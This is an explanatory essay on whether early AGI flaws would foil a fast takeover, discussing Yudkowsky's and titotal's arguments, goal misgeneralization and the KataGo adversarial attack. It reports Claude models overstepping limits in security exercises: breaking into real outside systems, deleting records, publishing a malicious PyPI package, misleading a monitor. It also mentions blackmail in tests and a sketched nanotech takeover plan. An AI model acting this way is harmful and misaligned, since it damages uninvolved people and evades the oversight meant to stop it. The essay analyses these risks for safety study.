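# Whether the first artificial general intelligence will be too buggy to carry out a fast takeover

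## The argument and the takeover scenario it answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. A chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for the technology company IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) require an AGI to match or exceed human abilities on any task, and they note that academics have reached no consensus on what would qualify. By that stricter definition, a system with one glaring weakness is not yet an AGI. The dispute about buggy AGI only makes sense under the looser definition, "roughly the full range", which allows for weaknesses.

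Some researchers fear that an AGI would be misaligned, meaning that it would have goals its developers never intended, and that it would pursue those goals against human opposition. They most fear a takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. A fast takeover would be complete within days to months of the first AGI, before people could study the system and respond.

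Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human level to far above it, while takeover is AI gaining control. Writers often confuse the two, but a fast takeoff need not bring a fast takeover. Suppose that a laboratory's AGI rewrites its own software and, in two weeks, goes from the level of a good engineer to well beyond any living scientist. Suppose also that the laboratory runs it on machines with no outside connection and reads everything it produces. At the end of the two weeks, the system controls nothing that it did not control at the start. It might get out a month later, or never. A pessimist would object that reading the output is itself a connection, through which a much cleverer system could influence its readers. That may be right, but it is a claim about how easily ability turns into control, which needs a separate argument.

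### The case for a fast takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave that argument its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He begins with the speed of AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. He infers that an AGI would not stop at human ability or learn at a human pace, and that nothing guarantees people enough time to react.

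Yudkowsky then argues that a sufficiently powerful mind would find takeover easy. In his scenario, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds better machinery. That machinery builds microscopic devices that spread through the atmosphere, enter human bloodstreams and strike everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what such a mind could do, so a flaw in this particular plan would not refute his general claim.

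Speed and ease together lead Yudkowsky to claim that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". By his own account, nearly all the danger comes from this requirement. Engineers usually learn by building something, seeing it break, and building it again. Developers can learn this way from weak AI systems, because people survive their failures. But Yudkowsky argues that some faults will appear only in stronger systems. For instance, a system has to be fairly clever before it can behave well on purpose to deceive the people testing it. In his scenario, the first time a misaligned system operates at a dangerous level, everyone dies, so nobody can learn from the failure. He thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people would work out which ideas are sound. He does not expect them to get either, since he estimates that within two years of the first group becoming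 able to destroy the world with AI, five more will be able to do so.

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success, since he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. His bar for a dangerous system is quite high, and his examples are a system that can design working nanotechnology, one that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that can manipulate people as if they were machines. A system might do most of the work of an office or a university without being able to do any of these things.

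The sceptics attack the view that any human-level AGI, once it exists, could take over fairly easily because of its reasoning, wide knowledge and speed of thought. Perhaps not many people hold the view in this form. One reader called it a straw man because pessimists also expect the first version to be a mess. According to this reader, they fear the first version that runs well enough to do much, because by then its developers will have removed enough bugs to make it a threat. Another reader said that some threshold for quick takeover must exist, and that it hardly matters whether it is called "human-level".

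### The reply from titotal

These readers were answering titotal, a computational physicist who posts under that name on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that have hosted much of the debate about AI catastrophe. He claims no expertise in machine learning. He told the second reader that the label does matter because it determines the order of events. If the threshold for takeover lies well above the first AGI, many earlier AGIs will exist before the first deadly one, and people can study them or use them against it. This answer is sound if enough time passes between the first AGI and the first deadly one for people to study the earlier systems.

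His underlying complaint is that people who calculate the risk from AI take it as nearly certain that an early rogue system would defeat humanity, yet do not even list this among their premises. He responded with a post on the bugginess of early AGI, and on 30 May 2023 he combined a short version of it with five other arguments in *The bullseye framework*.

The title refers to a pair of targets. Pessimists often argue that, of all the AGIs that could exist, only a tiny fraction have goals that leave people safe, so the one that developers build will probably miss. titotal objects that developers do not pick systems at random and will throw out the ones that behave badly. He then adds a target that he thinks the pessimists leave out. To conquer humanity an AI must also be able to, and most possible AGIs are not. He can name eight billion general intelligences that fall short, namely the human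 population. Crossing the question of motive with the question of capability gives four cases, under his names for them:

| | Does not aim to kill or enslave humanity | Aims to kill or enslave humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Could not conquer the world** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Could conquer the world** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

A flawed tool can still hurt people, by accident or through misuse. A friendly superman could do great good, but also some harm where it misreads what people want. titotal places most hope in the warning-shot case, in which a hostile AI that is too weak to win attacks and loses. People then guard against the plan it tried and put more money and staff into safety research, which makes a takeover harder for the next hostile AI. But a weak, hostile system gives a warning only if it acts or someone catches it plotting. titotal acknowledges that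 weaker systems may be less inclined to attempt a takeover because they can see that they would lose.

His reasons for thinking that an early AGI will belong in the upper row include the sheer difficulty of the task and the need for slow physical experiments. The argument from bugs is a separate line, with six steps:

| | Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All complex software has bugs, and all human and animal minds have flaws. | What counts as a bug in an artificial mind |
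| 2 | An early AGI will therefore have flaws too. | Why an early AGI would be expected to have flaws; Whether serious flaws rule out general intelligence |
| 3 | Development removes flaws mainly in the domains where developers test the system. | Why an early AGI would be expected to have flaws |
| 4 | Taking over the world lies outside those domains. | Why an early AGI would be expected to have flaws |
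| 5 | A takeover tolerates few errors. | What flawed but capable humans show; How errors accumulate over a takeover plan; Whether capable systems fail at random or in pursuit of a goal |
| 6 | The first AGIs will therefore fail at takeover, which gives people time. | How long the early flaws would last; Whether a flawed AGI would act early or wait |

The argument moves from the first premise to the second by a rule about the burden of proof. If all complex software, humans and animals share a property, titotal proposes to presume that an AGI will have it too, unless someone gives a very good reason to think otherwise. He concedes that the rule can fail, since all existing software, people and animals share the property "is not an AGI", which an AGI would lack. Even where the rule holds, it shows only that an AGI will have some flaws, and a flaw such as muddling the rules of cricket would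 not make it any safer. The next three premises therefore have to show that an AGI's flaws would spoil a takeover.

According to titotal, nobody will debug the geopolitical skills of a system whose job is to make paperclips, and no training data exist for running a secret worldwide conspiracy. He compares such a system to a perfect reasoner that is put into a robot body and asked to do a backflip. It will fall over on the first attempt, however many manuals it has read. He thinks a takeover plan is bound to contain steps like this, because it is long and depends on large numbers of unpredictable people. Humans also hold the resources, can live and fight without computers or electricity, and can delete the AI at any moment until it openly rebels. The AI loses if they discover the plot before it is ready, so it too has to succeed on its first critical try.

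titotal accepted as fair a reader's summary of his core argument, which was that neither an AGI's good behaviour nor its competence will carry over reliably to situations unlike those in its training. Yudkowsky agrees about good behaviour. He says in *AGI Ruin* that alignment must survive a large jump from safe training conditions to dangerous ones, and he does not expect it to. But he rejects the claim about competence. In his example, a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He also argues that any AI able to build nanotechnology must have skills that reach far beyond its training, because no developer can train it on a million failed attempts at nanotechnology.

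This is the main point on which they disagree, and neither man's argument settles it. Yudkowsky's shows that a system capable of such feats would generalise well, but not that the first AGI will be such a system. titotal's paperclip example assumes a specialist, but companies have good reason to train AI in strategic planning, cybersecurity, persuasion and running large organisations, and much of a takeover would consist of those things. When a commenter pressed him on training methods, titotal granted that an AI trained across a huge number of domains is far more likely to succeed at takeover than one built to solve mathematics problems. He held that any method would still leave gaps, since a system that learns by watching experts use computers misses whatever they do away from the computer. How far the fourth premise holds therefore depends on how developers train the system, and the general-purpose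 models that companies now sell are much closer to the broadly trained kind than to the paperclip-maker.

titotal does not say that AGI could never be a threat. In the discussion of his earlier post he limited himself to the claim that the threshold for subjugating humanity is much higher than "any AGI". In *The bullseye framework* he goes further and says he does not believe AGI will ever reach the "human extinction" cell. The argument from bugs cannot carry that claim by itself. It concerns early systems, and the stronger conclusion leans on his other arguments, among them that safe motives are easier to produce than pessimists think and that safe AGIs would help to hold down unsafe ones.

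He also considers AI dangerous. He thinks there may be a lot of death and destruction before a safe outcome is reached, and he sees malevolent people using AI as a bigger danger than AI pursuing its own goals. He has argued for regulation because companies and governments already deploy algorithms they do not fully understand. In 2023 he suspected that AGI was decades away, but none of the six premises depends on when it arrives.

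In titotal's 2023 version of the argument, flaws make a takeover attempt fail. His January 2024 post, *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, adds that flaws also make the attempt happen sooner. In his own summary of the post, reproduced in *titotal on AI risk scepticism* (Grilo, 2024), a foolish AI underestimates what it needs to beat humanity and attacks too soon.

### An older quarrel about the first run

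People were arguing about buggy first versions well before titotal. In one early forum exchange, a sceptic mocked the inference that the AGI people build will be a catastrophe because almost any possible AGI would be. He pointed out that almost any possible computer program crashes, yet people use working programs every day. Defenders of the inference replied that programs work because programmers run them, watch them crash and fix them before anyone else sees them. They had in mind a "seed AI", a starting program that improves itself until it is far more capable than its makers. They said it would try to take over the world on its first run, so its makers would have no chance to debug it.

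Another participant thought that a seed AI would almost certainly crash on its first run, and that developers would produce many mentally crippled systems before one good enough to be dangerous. Neither side had any evidence. Developers now train large models gradually and test intermediate versions along the way, so there is no single moment when the AI is switched on, which both sides had imagined. This fits the sceptic's guess about many defective predecessors better than it fits a takeover on the first run.

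One pessimist replied that if the code is that buggy, the first version whose intelligence works at all is very unlikely to have goals that work too. The change in practice does not affect this reply. The sceptic was counting on bugs in how the system carries out tasks, while the pessimist feared bugs in how it decides what to do. A single program can easily have both, and developers may well fix the first kind sooner, because nobody will buy a system that fails at its tasks.

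## What counts as a bug in an artificial mind

When titotal first posted the argument from bugs, a commenter complained that he used "bug" for everything from a program that crashes when it divides by zero to a person's false beliefs. titotal agreed that anyone taking the topic further should separate the kinds. The distinction matters because a crash can stop a takeover halfway, while some other flaws make an attempt more likely.

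For this argument, a bug is any lasting feature of a system that makes it worse at achieving its own aims or its designers' aims. The same feature can be a bug by one standard and not by the other. For example, a flaw that makes an AI bungle an escape attempt is a bug relative to the AI's aims, but it benefits the designers. If the AI escapes smoothly, it has a severe bug by the designers' standard, even though it is achieving its own aims.

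### Seven kinds of flaw

Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* provides several good examples. It examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

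That error was a tool failure, a fault in the software around the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then broke into third-party systems. Crashes and tool failures would hamper a takeover if they happened at a step the AI could try only once. In these exercises, however, they removed a barrier to the AI's actions and a way for it to stop.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but falsely assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the false belief contributed substantially to the attack. A false belief about how an army guards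 its networks could also ruin a takeover plan.

The bugs titotal has in mind are mostly missing skills. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI agents, which use tools and act without step-by-step instructions, still fail at very specific tasks and at tasks with many steps, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, a summary by the German research centre DFKI. A missing skill protects people if a takeover plan needs it and the AI can neither learn it nor find a person or program to supply it.

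A system can also have a skill but use it erratically. One of the four Claude models, an unreleased research model, identified its target as real partway through its attack and stopped. When Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model kept attacking in most reruns. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that varies from run to run. Erratic performance would make a long plan with no second chances more likely to fail, but it also means developers can infer little about the next run from one reassuring test.

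Some weaknesses do little damage until an opponent exploits them, as people have done with superhuman Go programs. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether agents working at a computer's command line would use relevant hints in their surroundings and ignore unrelated instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 73% of tasks on a standard benchmark but scored 23% on this test, because it often finished the task and also carried out the unrelated instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved a similar 70% on the benchmark but scored 72% on this test by refusing those instructions. Defenders could plant instructions to disrupt a rogue AI with this weakness, and criminals could do the same to an obedient one.

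Poor judgement of one's own ability is harder to illustrate. The research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It may have trusted its own tests too much, but Anthropic attributes the mistake to a bias towards continuing the task, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. Training may also reduce this flaw. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that training rewards a model for knowing what it knows, and for understanding its own abilities when it chooses between courses of action. This reward improves self-knowledge only on the kinds of task included in training.

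The standard example of a wrong goal comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as going for the coin throughout training.

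| Kind of flaw | Does it lower the chance that a takeover succeeds? | Does it raise the chance of an attempt or of accidental harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or tool failure | Yes, at steps the AI can try only once | Accidents, especially if a safeguard breaks |
| False belief | Yes, if the plan rests on it | Both: the AI may misjudge its target or its opponents |
| Missing skill | Yes, unless the AI can learn it or get help | Some accidents |
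| Erratic performance | Yes, over many steps without retries | Accidents, because good behaviour in a test may not recur |
| Exploitable weak spot | Yes, if defenders find it in time | Accidents and misuse |
| Overconfidence | It spoils the timing but removes no ability | Both |
| Wrong goals | No | Both: they supply the motive |

The flaws in the last two rows, wrong goals and overconfidence, do not protect people. An AI with the wrong goals keeps its skills and uses them for other ends. An overconfident AI loses more often when it attacks, but it also attacks more readily. Suppose two hostile systems each have a 5% chance of winning if they attack today. The one that judges its odds correctly waits, while the overconfident one attacks. The overconfident system is no weaker than the other, and its attack exposes people to a 5% chance of losing everything, along with whatever damage a failed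 attack does. A failed attack may also give people a useful warning, but whether that leaves them better off depends on what the patient system would have done later.

### Misalignment is a bug too

The commenter also objected to titotal's claim that the bugginess of AI was very good for safety. The commenter argued that the whole field of AI safety exists because AIs will have bugs, meaning departures from the behaviour people want, so an AI without bugs would be safer. titotal conceded this and edited the passage.

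This concession matters more than the edit suggests, because a pessimist can accept titotal's first two premises and add only that some of an early AGI's bugs will be in its goals. The claim that AI will be buggy is therefore a premise of both the case for danger and the case for safety, and it favours neither without a further claim about where the bugs will be. titotal thinks perfect alignment and perfect rationality are both more or less impossible. He hopes that imperfect rationality will give people enough breathing room to make alignment good enough to avert extinction.

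Some of the confusion is over words. A forum post, *Alignment and capabilities*, notes that if alignment means doing what the programmers intend, then a chess program that wins more games is better aligned, because its programmers intended it to win. By that definition, all incompetence is misalignment. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the International AI Safety Report similarly classes both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions.

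*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, treats AI mistakes and misalignment as separate sources of harm. The company expects mistakes to cause severe harm much less often because they involve no adversary, so ordinary engineering practices such as testing can drastically reduce the risk. This is reassuring about accidents but less helpful to titotal's argument, because testing that removes mistakes also removes some of the incompetence he is counting on.

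Even with clear definitions, a real failure can be hard to classify. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. It later judged that the models were misaligned. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Researchers reran that episode too, with different evidence. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better information had restrained Opus 4.7 far more readily. If correcting a model's belief changes its behaviour, the belief was probably at fault; otherwise, the fault more likely lies in its goals.

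The distinction also matters for repairs. Ngo and colleagues describe an AI that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions would probably make the AI more competent in new situations. But if the scoring is biased, better predictions can make things worse, because the AI plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

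### Whether competence or alignment fails first

According to the summary that titotal accepted, alignment and competence both generalize poorly to unfamiliar situations. Langosco and colleagues argue that when an agent's skills fail in such situations, the only risk is an accident caused by incompetence, whereas an agent that keeps its skills but loses its intended goal can use those skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. titotal's argument therefore also requires competence to fail before alignment does, or at least before the AI has control.

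Bugs can prevent a takeover only if it includes at least one step that the AI cannot avoid, cannot perform with the skills it got from training, and cannot practise in secret or hand to someone else. The AI must reach that step while people can still stop it, and people must survive the failed attempt.

Yudkowsky expects the opposite order. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, because they produce wrong predictions that training then corrects, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the intended one in every training case and differs elsewhere. He also thinks that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training can find, and that alignment has no such core. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that the bias of neural network training towards simple solutions favours acting smart in new situations more than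 acting aligned.

Yudkowsky's point about correction is a good one, but experience corrects a system's beliefs only where the system has tested them against the world. An AI that has never run a secret conspiracy, and has little data from anyone who has, may have many wrong expectations about conspiracies that nothing has corrected. He would reply that a strong enough reasoner can work out most of the rest, but whether the first AGI will be that strong is again an open question.

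*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) also offers a direct argument for titotal's order, which is that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. It notes that reward models, which score an AI's output during training, are often much smaller and easier to train than the main model. If judging is generally easier, an AI's understanding of what people want should extend further than its ability to act. But an AI can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

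The experiments support Yudkowsky less than they first seem to. In the coin game, and in similar tests with mazes and keys, agents kept their skills in the new setting but did not pursue the intended goal. However, the researchers had changed only what distinguished the intended goal from the one the agent had learned, and had left the obstacles alone. If they had changed the obstacles too, the agent might have fallen into a pit. A takeover would change both the obstacles and the temptations. Counting published cases can't settle whether skills or goals fail first, because *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper on the same phenomenon, counts a case only if the system still has the skills to achieve the intended goal.

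Mythos 5 was in a less artificial situation. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of being real or simulated. The model's alignment failed, but its skills held up well. When it couldn't find the cryptocurrency it needed to pay for a phone number, it found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. But the exercise called for breaking into computers, and the new element was the uncertainty about whether the victims were real. A takeover would also require the model to do things that nobody had assigned it.

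Developers' choices about training can produce this order. Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour for Claude 4 consisted of chat, even though the models could act as agents with tools. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues attribute much of the models' misbehaviour in tests, including blackmail, to this gap in training. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem more generally and cites a misaligned model whose behaviour standard training corrected in chat but not in agentic tasks.

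The gap can narrow, but how far alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations depends heavily on the training method. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the test, which cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for refusing brought it to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma matched the best results from larger sets of test-like examples, even though these conversations looked much less like the test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs helped on questions close to the stories, but the benefit disappeared in agentic tests.

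Competence and alignment are also partly related. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared how well 14 models kept to their assigned tasks. Capability explained 43% of the differences on one benchmark and 50% on another, while a component independent of capability explained 39% on both. More capable models tend to be better aligned in this narrow sense, though many exceptions are possible. These results don't settle the order, which could differ from one AGI to the next.

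### Flaws in one domain and flaws in reasoning

Any of these flaws can be narrow or broad. An AI that cannot do a backflip has a flaw in one domain, and if it knows its limits, it can choose plans that don't require backflips. A flaw in general reasoning affects every domain. titotal gives the example of a reasoner that is almost certain the earth is flat. It can update its beliefs by the correct rule and still never recover, because it explains each contrary observation with a more elaborate conspiracy. Its false belief about geography then distorts its view of pilots, governments and physics.

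A broad flaw need not cripple a model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing its task. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Claude Fable 5 had shown a similar habit in a business exercise, where it rationalised price-fixing after calling it unethical. This flaw appears across domains, yet in the PyPI case it did not stop the model from getting into real systems. It also helped hide what was happening, because when Anthropic later tested a new automated monitor on the episode, the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated.

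titotal's premises about testing concern flaws confined to one domain, since those are the ones that developers can easily miss. His premise that a takeover tolerates few errors is easier to defend for broad flaws, which an AI cannot avoid by choosing a different plan. But a broad flaw severe enough to ruin every takeover plan would probably ruin a good deal of ordinary work too, and developers would then notice it, or the system would not count as an AGI. The argument works best for flaws between these extremes, narrow enough to leave everyday work intact but wide enough that no route to takeover avoids them.

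## Why an early AGI would be expected to have flaws

titotal's presumption that an AGI will have flaws is an induction from all existing software, humans and animals. Inductions of this form have a mixed record. Before 2016, every program, person and animal shared the property of playing Go no better than the best human players. Then Go programs overtook the professionals, and anyone who had presumed that the next program would share the property was wrong. Yet the new programs kept another property that all earlier players had, which is that they make mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared programs of this type with perfect play in two small games, where a computer can work out the best move, and concluded that superhuman play is not the same as perfect play.

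Nobody had played superhuman Go because nobody had yet built a strong enough program. Every player had also made mistakes, but for a more lasting reason. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no player can examine them all, and every player relies on shortcuts that sometimes fail. An induction is much safer when the cause of the property in the old cases is also present in the new one.

### Whether the causes of flaws carry over to an AGI

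In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Stephen Wolfram proposes a lasting cause of software bugs. He studies Turing machines, which are very simple models of a computer that read and write symbols on a tape according to a short table of rules. One machine with only three internal states seems to add one to any number it receives. It is correct up to 6, then turns 7 into 9. A four-state machine is correct up to 62, then turns 63 into 72. Wolfram argues that once a program's behaviour is at all complicated, people generally have to run it to find out what it will do with a given input. If they could foresee everything it would do, they would already have the answers and no reason to run it. So any program worth running can do things its makers didn't foresee, and they call the unwelcome ones bugs.

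He also counts 8,934 three-state machines that add one correctly to every number, and for some even simpler machines he formally proves that no bug will ever appear. But such a proof requires an exact statement of what the program should do, such as "add one", and nobody can write one for the full range of human intellectual work. An AGI will also be very large, and its developers will be able to test it in only a tiny fraction of the situations it could meet. The causes of bugs in ordinary software therefore apply fully to an AGI.

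Evidence from living minds applies less well to AGI. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* observes that people can barely multiply two smallish numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of complex mathematical structures in memory and work on them all at once. It also describes human scientific reasoning as full of blind spots and motivated thinking, and notes that scientists have taken decades to make technically simple advances. On this view, human flaws mostly show how much room there is to improve on human ability. Many of these flaws come from the brain's small size and the way it evolved, so an AGI need not share them, although a model that learns from human writing may pick up some human errors.

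So it is reasonable to presume that an early AGI will have flaws, but the induction gives little idea which ones, or how likely they are to spoil a takeover. Suppose that an early AGI has 1,000 flaws, and that each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruining the AGI's takeover plan. The chance that at least one flaw ruins the plan is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each flaw has only a 1-in-10,000 chance, the figure falls to about 10%. The induction gives no grounds for choosing between these two probabilities, so the choice has to rest on titotal's claim about testing. If developers fix the flaws that show up in everyday work and leave the rest, the surviving flaws will mostly be in places where a takeover would run into them.

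### What developers test and what they leave alone

titotal's reasoning about testing is partly economic. In the discussion under his original post, *the first agi will be a buggy mess*, he pointed out that AI systems were extraordinarily stupid at anything outside their training, and that investors funded them lavishly all the same. Nobody was eager to give the image generator DALL-E a detailed understanding of quantum mechanics. Developers fix the flaws that hurt a product at its job, and they have little reason to pay for anything more.

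He also suggested that developers could take advantage of this by deliberately keeping AI systems ignorant of a few dangerous subjects, such as biochemistry, perhaps without making them worse at their work. A commenter objected that some laboratory would realise that a less ignorant AI is more useful and would build one by default. Another wanted to also give AI systems false beliefs that promote safety, but had second thoughts when someone suggested that an AI might conclude from this that deception is a good way to control others.

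Critics mostly attacked the assumption that a takeover lies outside what developers test, since companies also want AI with skills such as planning and persuasion. One reader argued that taking control of people has far more in common with running a multinational corporation than playing chess has with holding sensible beliefs about conspiracies. (titotal had cited the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose conspiracy theories did his chess no harm.)

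A more sceptical reader answered that people also train in all these skills, yet nobody excels at all of them, and a single AI would have to be close to the best in each to take over the world. The critic replied that the skills of general-purpose models tend to improve together, as they did between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. The sceptic compared this to a child who gets better at everything between the ages of ten and twenty but will still have to specialise as an adult. titotal similarly argues that a champion triathlete would lose a relay race to a team of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner.

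The sceptical reader eventually agreed that an unspecialised AI might, given enough time, overtake even the best human specialists, and relied instead on other AI systems to hold it in check. This concession considerably weakens the argument from bugs, because rival systems, rather than the AGI's own flaws, would then have to prevent a takeover. The outcome would depend on whether capable rivals exist when the first AGI appears and whether they take humanity's side.

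Still, a takeover would require familiar skills under unfamiliar conditions. The managers of a multinational depend on banks that honour payments, courts that enforce contracts and employees who know whom they work for. Conspirators have to work without much of this support while other people are looking for them. A developer who tests an AI's ability to run a company learns something about its ability to run a conspiracy, but probably less than the overlap in skills would suggest. Cybersecurity is different, because developers already test their models by having them attack defended computers.

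Testing may also cover some stages of a takeover much better than others. One commenter thought that the opening moves, such as persuading someone to let the AI out, would be fairly similar to what an AI does in training, and the later stages less so. The AI could then keep getting better at starting a takeover without getting much better at finishing one.

A general intelligence might fill such gaps by itself. Another commenter observed that educated people don't need a course in every subject, because they can find books and work things out, and saw no clear reason why an AGI would be different. The reply was that intelligent beings differ in what they can learn. Most people seem unable to do high-quality philosophy, for example, and an AGI might have similar trouble with social skills or long-term planning. Social skills now seem an unlikely weakness, since language models converse well,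 but the general point is plausible.

### Whether an AGI could correct its own flaws

A commenter in the same discussion expected the first AGI to have surprisingly few general flaws, such as odd ways of thinking or false assumptions about the world. The commenter drew on an essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about a system that learns by trial and error across many domains. Accurate beliefs earn such a system more reward, so it should come to understand the world accurately, including its own mental bugs. It may then start to repair them, because that also brings more reward in the long run.

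titotal's answer is that a flawed system also corrects itself in a flawed way. His example is the flat-earther who explains away all contrary evidence, but it is less convincing once it has numbers in it.

A reasoner who follows the standard rule for updating beliefs, Bayes' rule, starts with some odds on a round earth. It then multiplies them, for each new observation, by the number of times more probable that observation would be on a round earth than on a flat one. Suppose that it begins with odds of one to a trillion, or 10⁻¹², and makes twelve independent observations that each favour a round earth tenfold:

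10⁻¹² × 10¹² = 1

The odds are now even, and six more observations of the same strength bring them to a million to one in favour of a round earth. Eighteen fairly ordinary pieces of evidence are therefore enough to overturn a false belief that looks unshakeable at the start.

The reasoner stays stuck if its initial odds on a round earth are exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. It can also stay stuck by misjudging the evidence. Suppose the flat-earther assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a flat earth on which conspirators fake every observation perfectly. Each observation is then just as probable under the conspiracy as on a round earth, so it cannot favour either. The evidence soon eliminates a flat earth without conspirators, but the reasoner began by treating the conspiracy as a billion times more probable than a round earth, and no number of photographs will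 change that ratio. This is the believer titotal describes, and to get stuck it needed both a false belief about the earth and a huge overestimate of what conspirators can do. Nine observations that no conspirator could fake, each favouring a round earth tenfold, would still bring the odds to about even.

Strong false beliefs are therefore a less reliable obstacle to takeover than titotal suggests. An AGI can correct them if it can gather good evidence and weigh it properly. Its flaws are more likely to last if they affect how it weighs evidence, or if the evidence is hard to get, as evidence about a takeover often would be. For example, an AGI that misjudges how closely a government watches for suspicious payments could test its belief by making some, but each payment could expose the plot.

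An AGI could also plan around a flaw or, as another commenter suggested, manipulate someone into training it in the missing skill. Both strategies work only for flaws the AGI knows about, and a system can be far better than any human at a task without knowing about a gross weakness in how it does the task.

### The attack on KataGo

The clearest experiment on such a weakness is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead before choosing a move. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

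The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's moves, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. Because the adversary began by playing at random, the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and gave it stronger opponents as it improved.

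The adversary first learned to exploit the rules by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games.

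The researchers repeated the attack against the patched program, and this time the adversary found a weakness in how KataGo plays Go. The adversary used about 14% as much training computation as KataGo and won more than 97% of games against it at 4,096 visits per move. Searching longer helped KataGo, but at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

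In the winning strategy, known as the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but fails to recognize the danger, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only a move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

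Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. It did no visible harm in normal play because normal opponents don't build such positions, and it took a trained attacker to find it.

The experiment strengthens titotal's claim about testing. KataGo's developers trained and tested it only on Go, yet a gross error in its play survived. Developers seem to remove flaws only from the situations their tests reach, which may be a small part of the domain. An AGI that has practised negotiation for years could still have a similar blind spot in negotiation. KataGo's misplaced confidence also suggests that an AGI might not know its own weaknesses well enough to plan around them.

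But the experiment gives less support to the claim that such flaws would stop a takeover. KataGo's flaw did it no harm until somebody searched for it, and the search required a fixed copy of the program and the equivalent of 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor. Splitting the work among many processors would shorten the search. An AGI's developers would have a copy to test, and could look for weaknesses before it rebelled. If they waited until a fast takeover had begun, they would have to be very quick or very lucky to find one in time.

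### Attempts to train the weakness away

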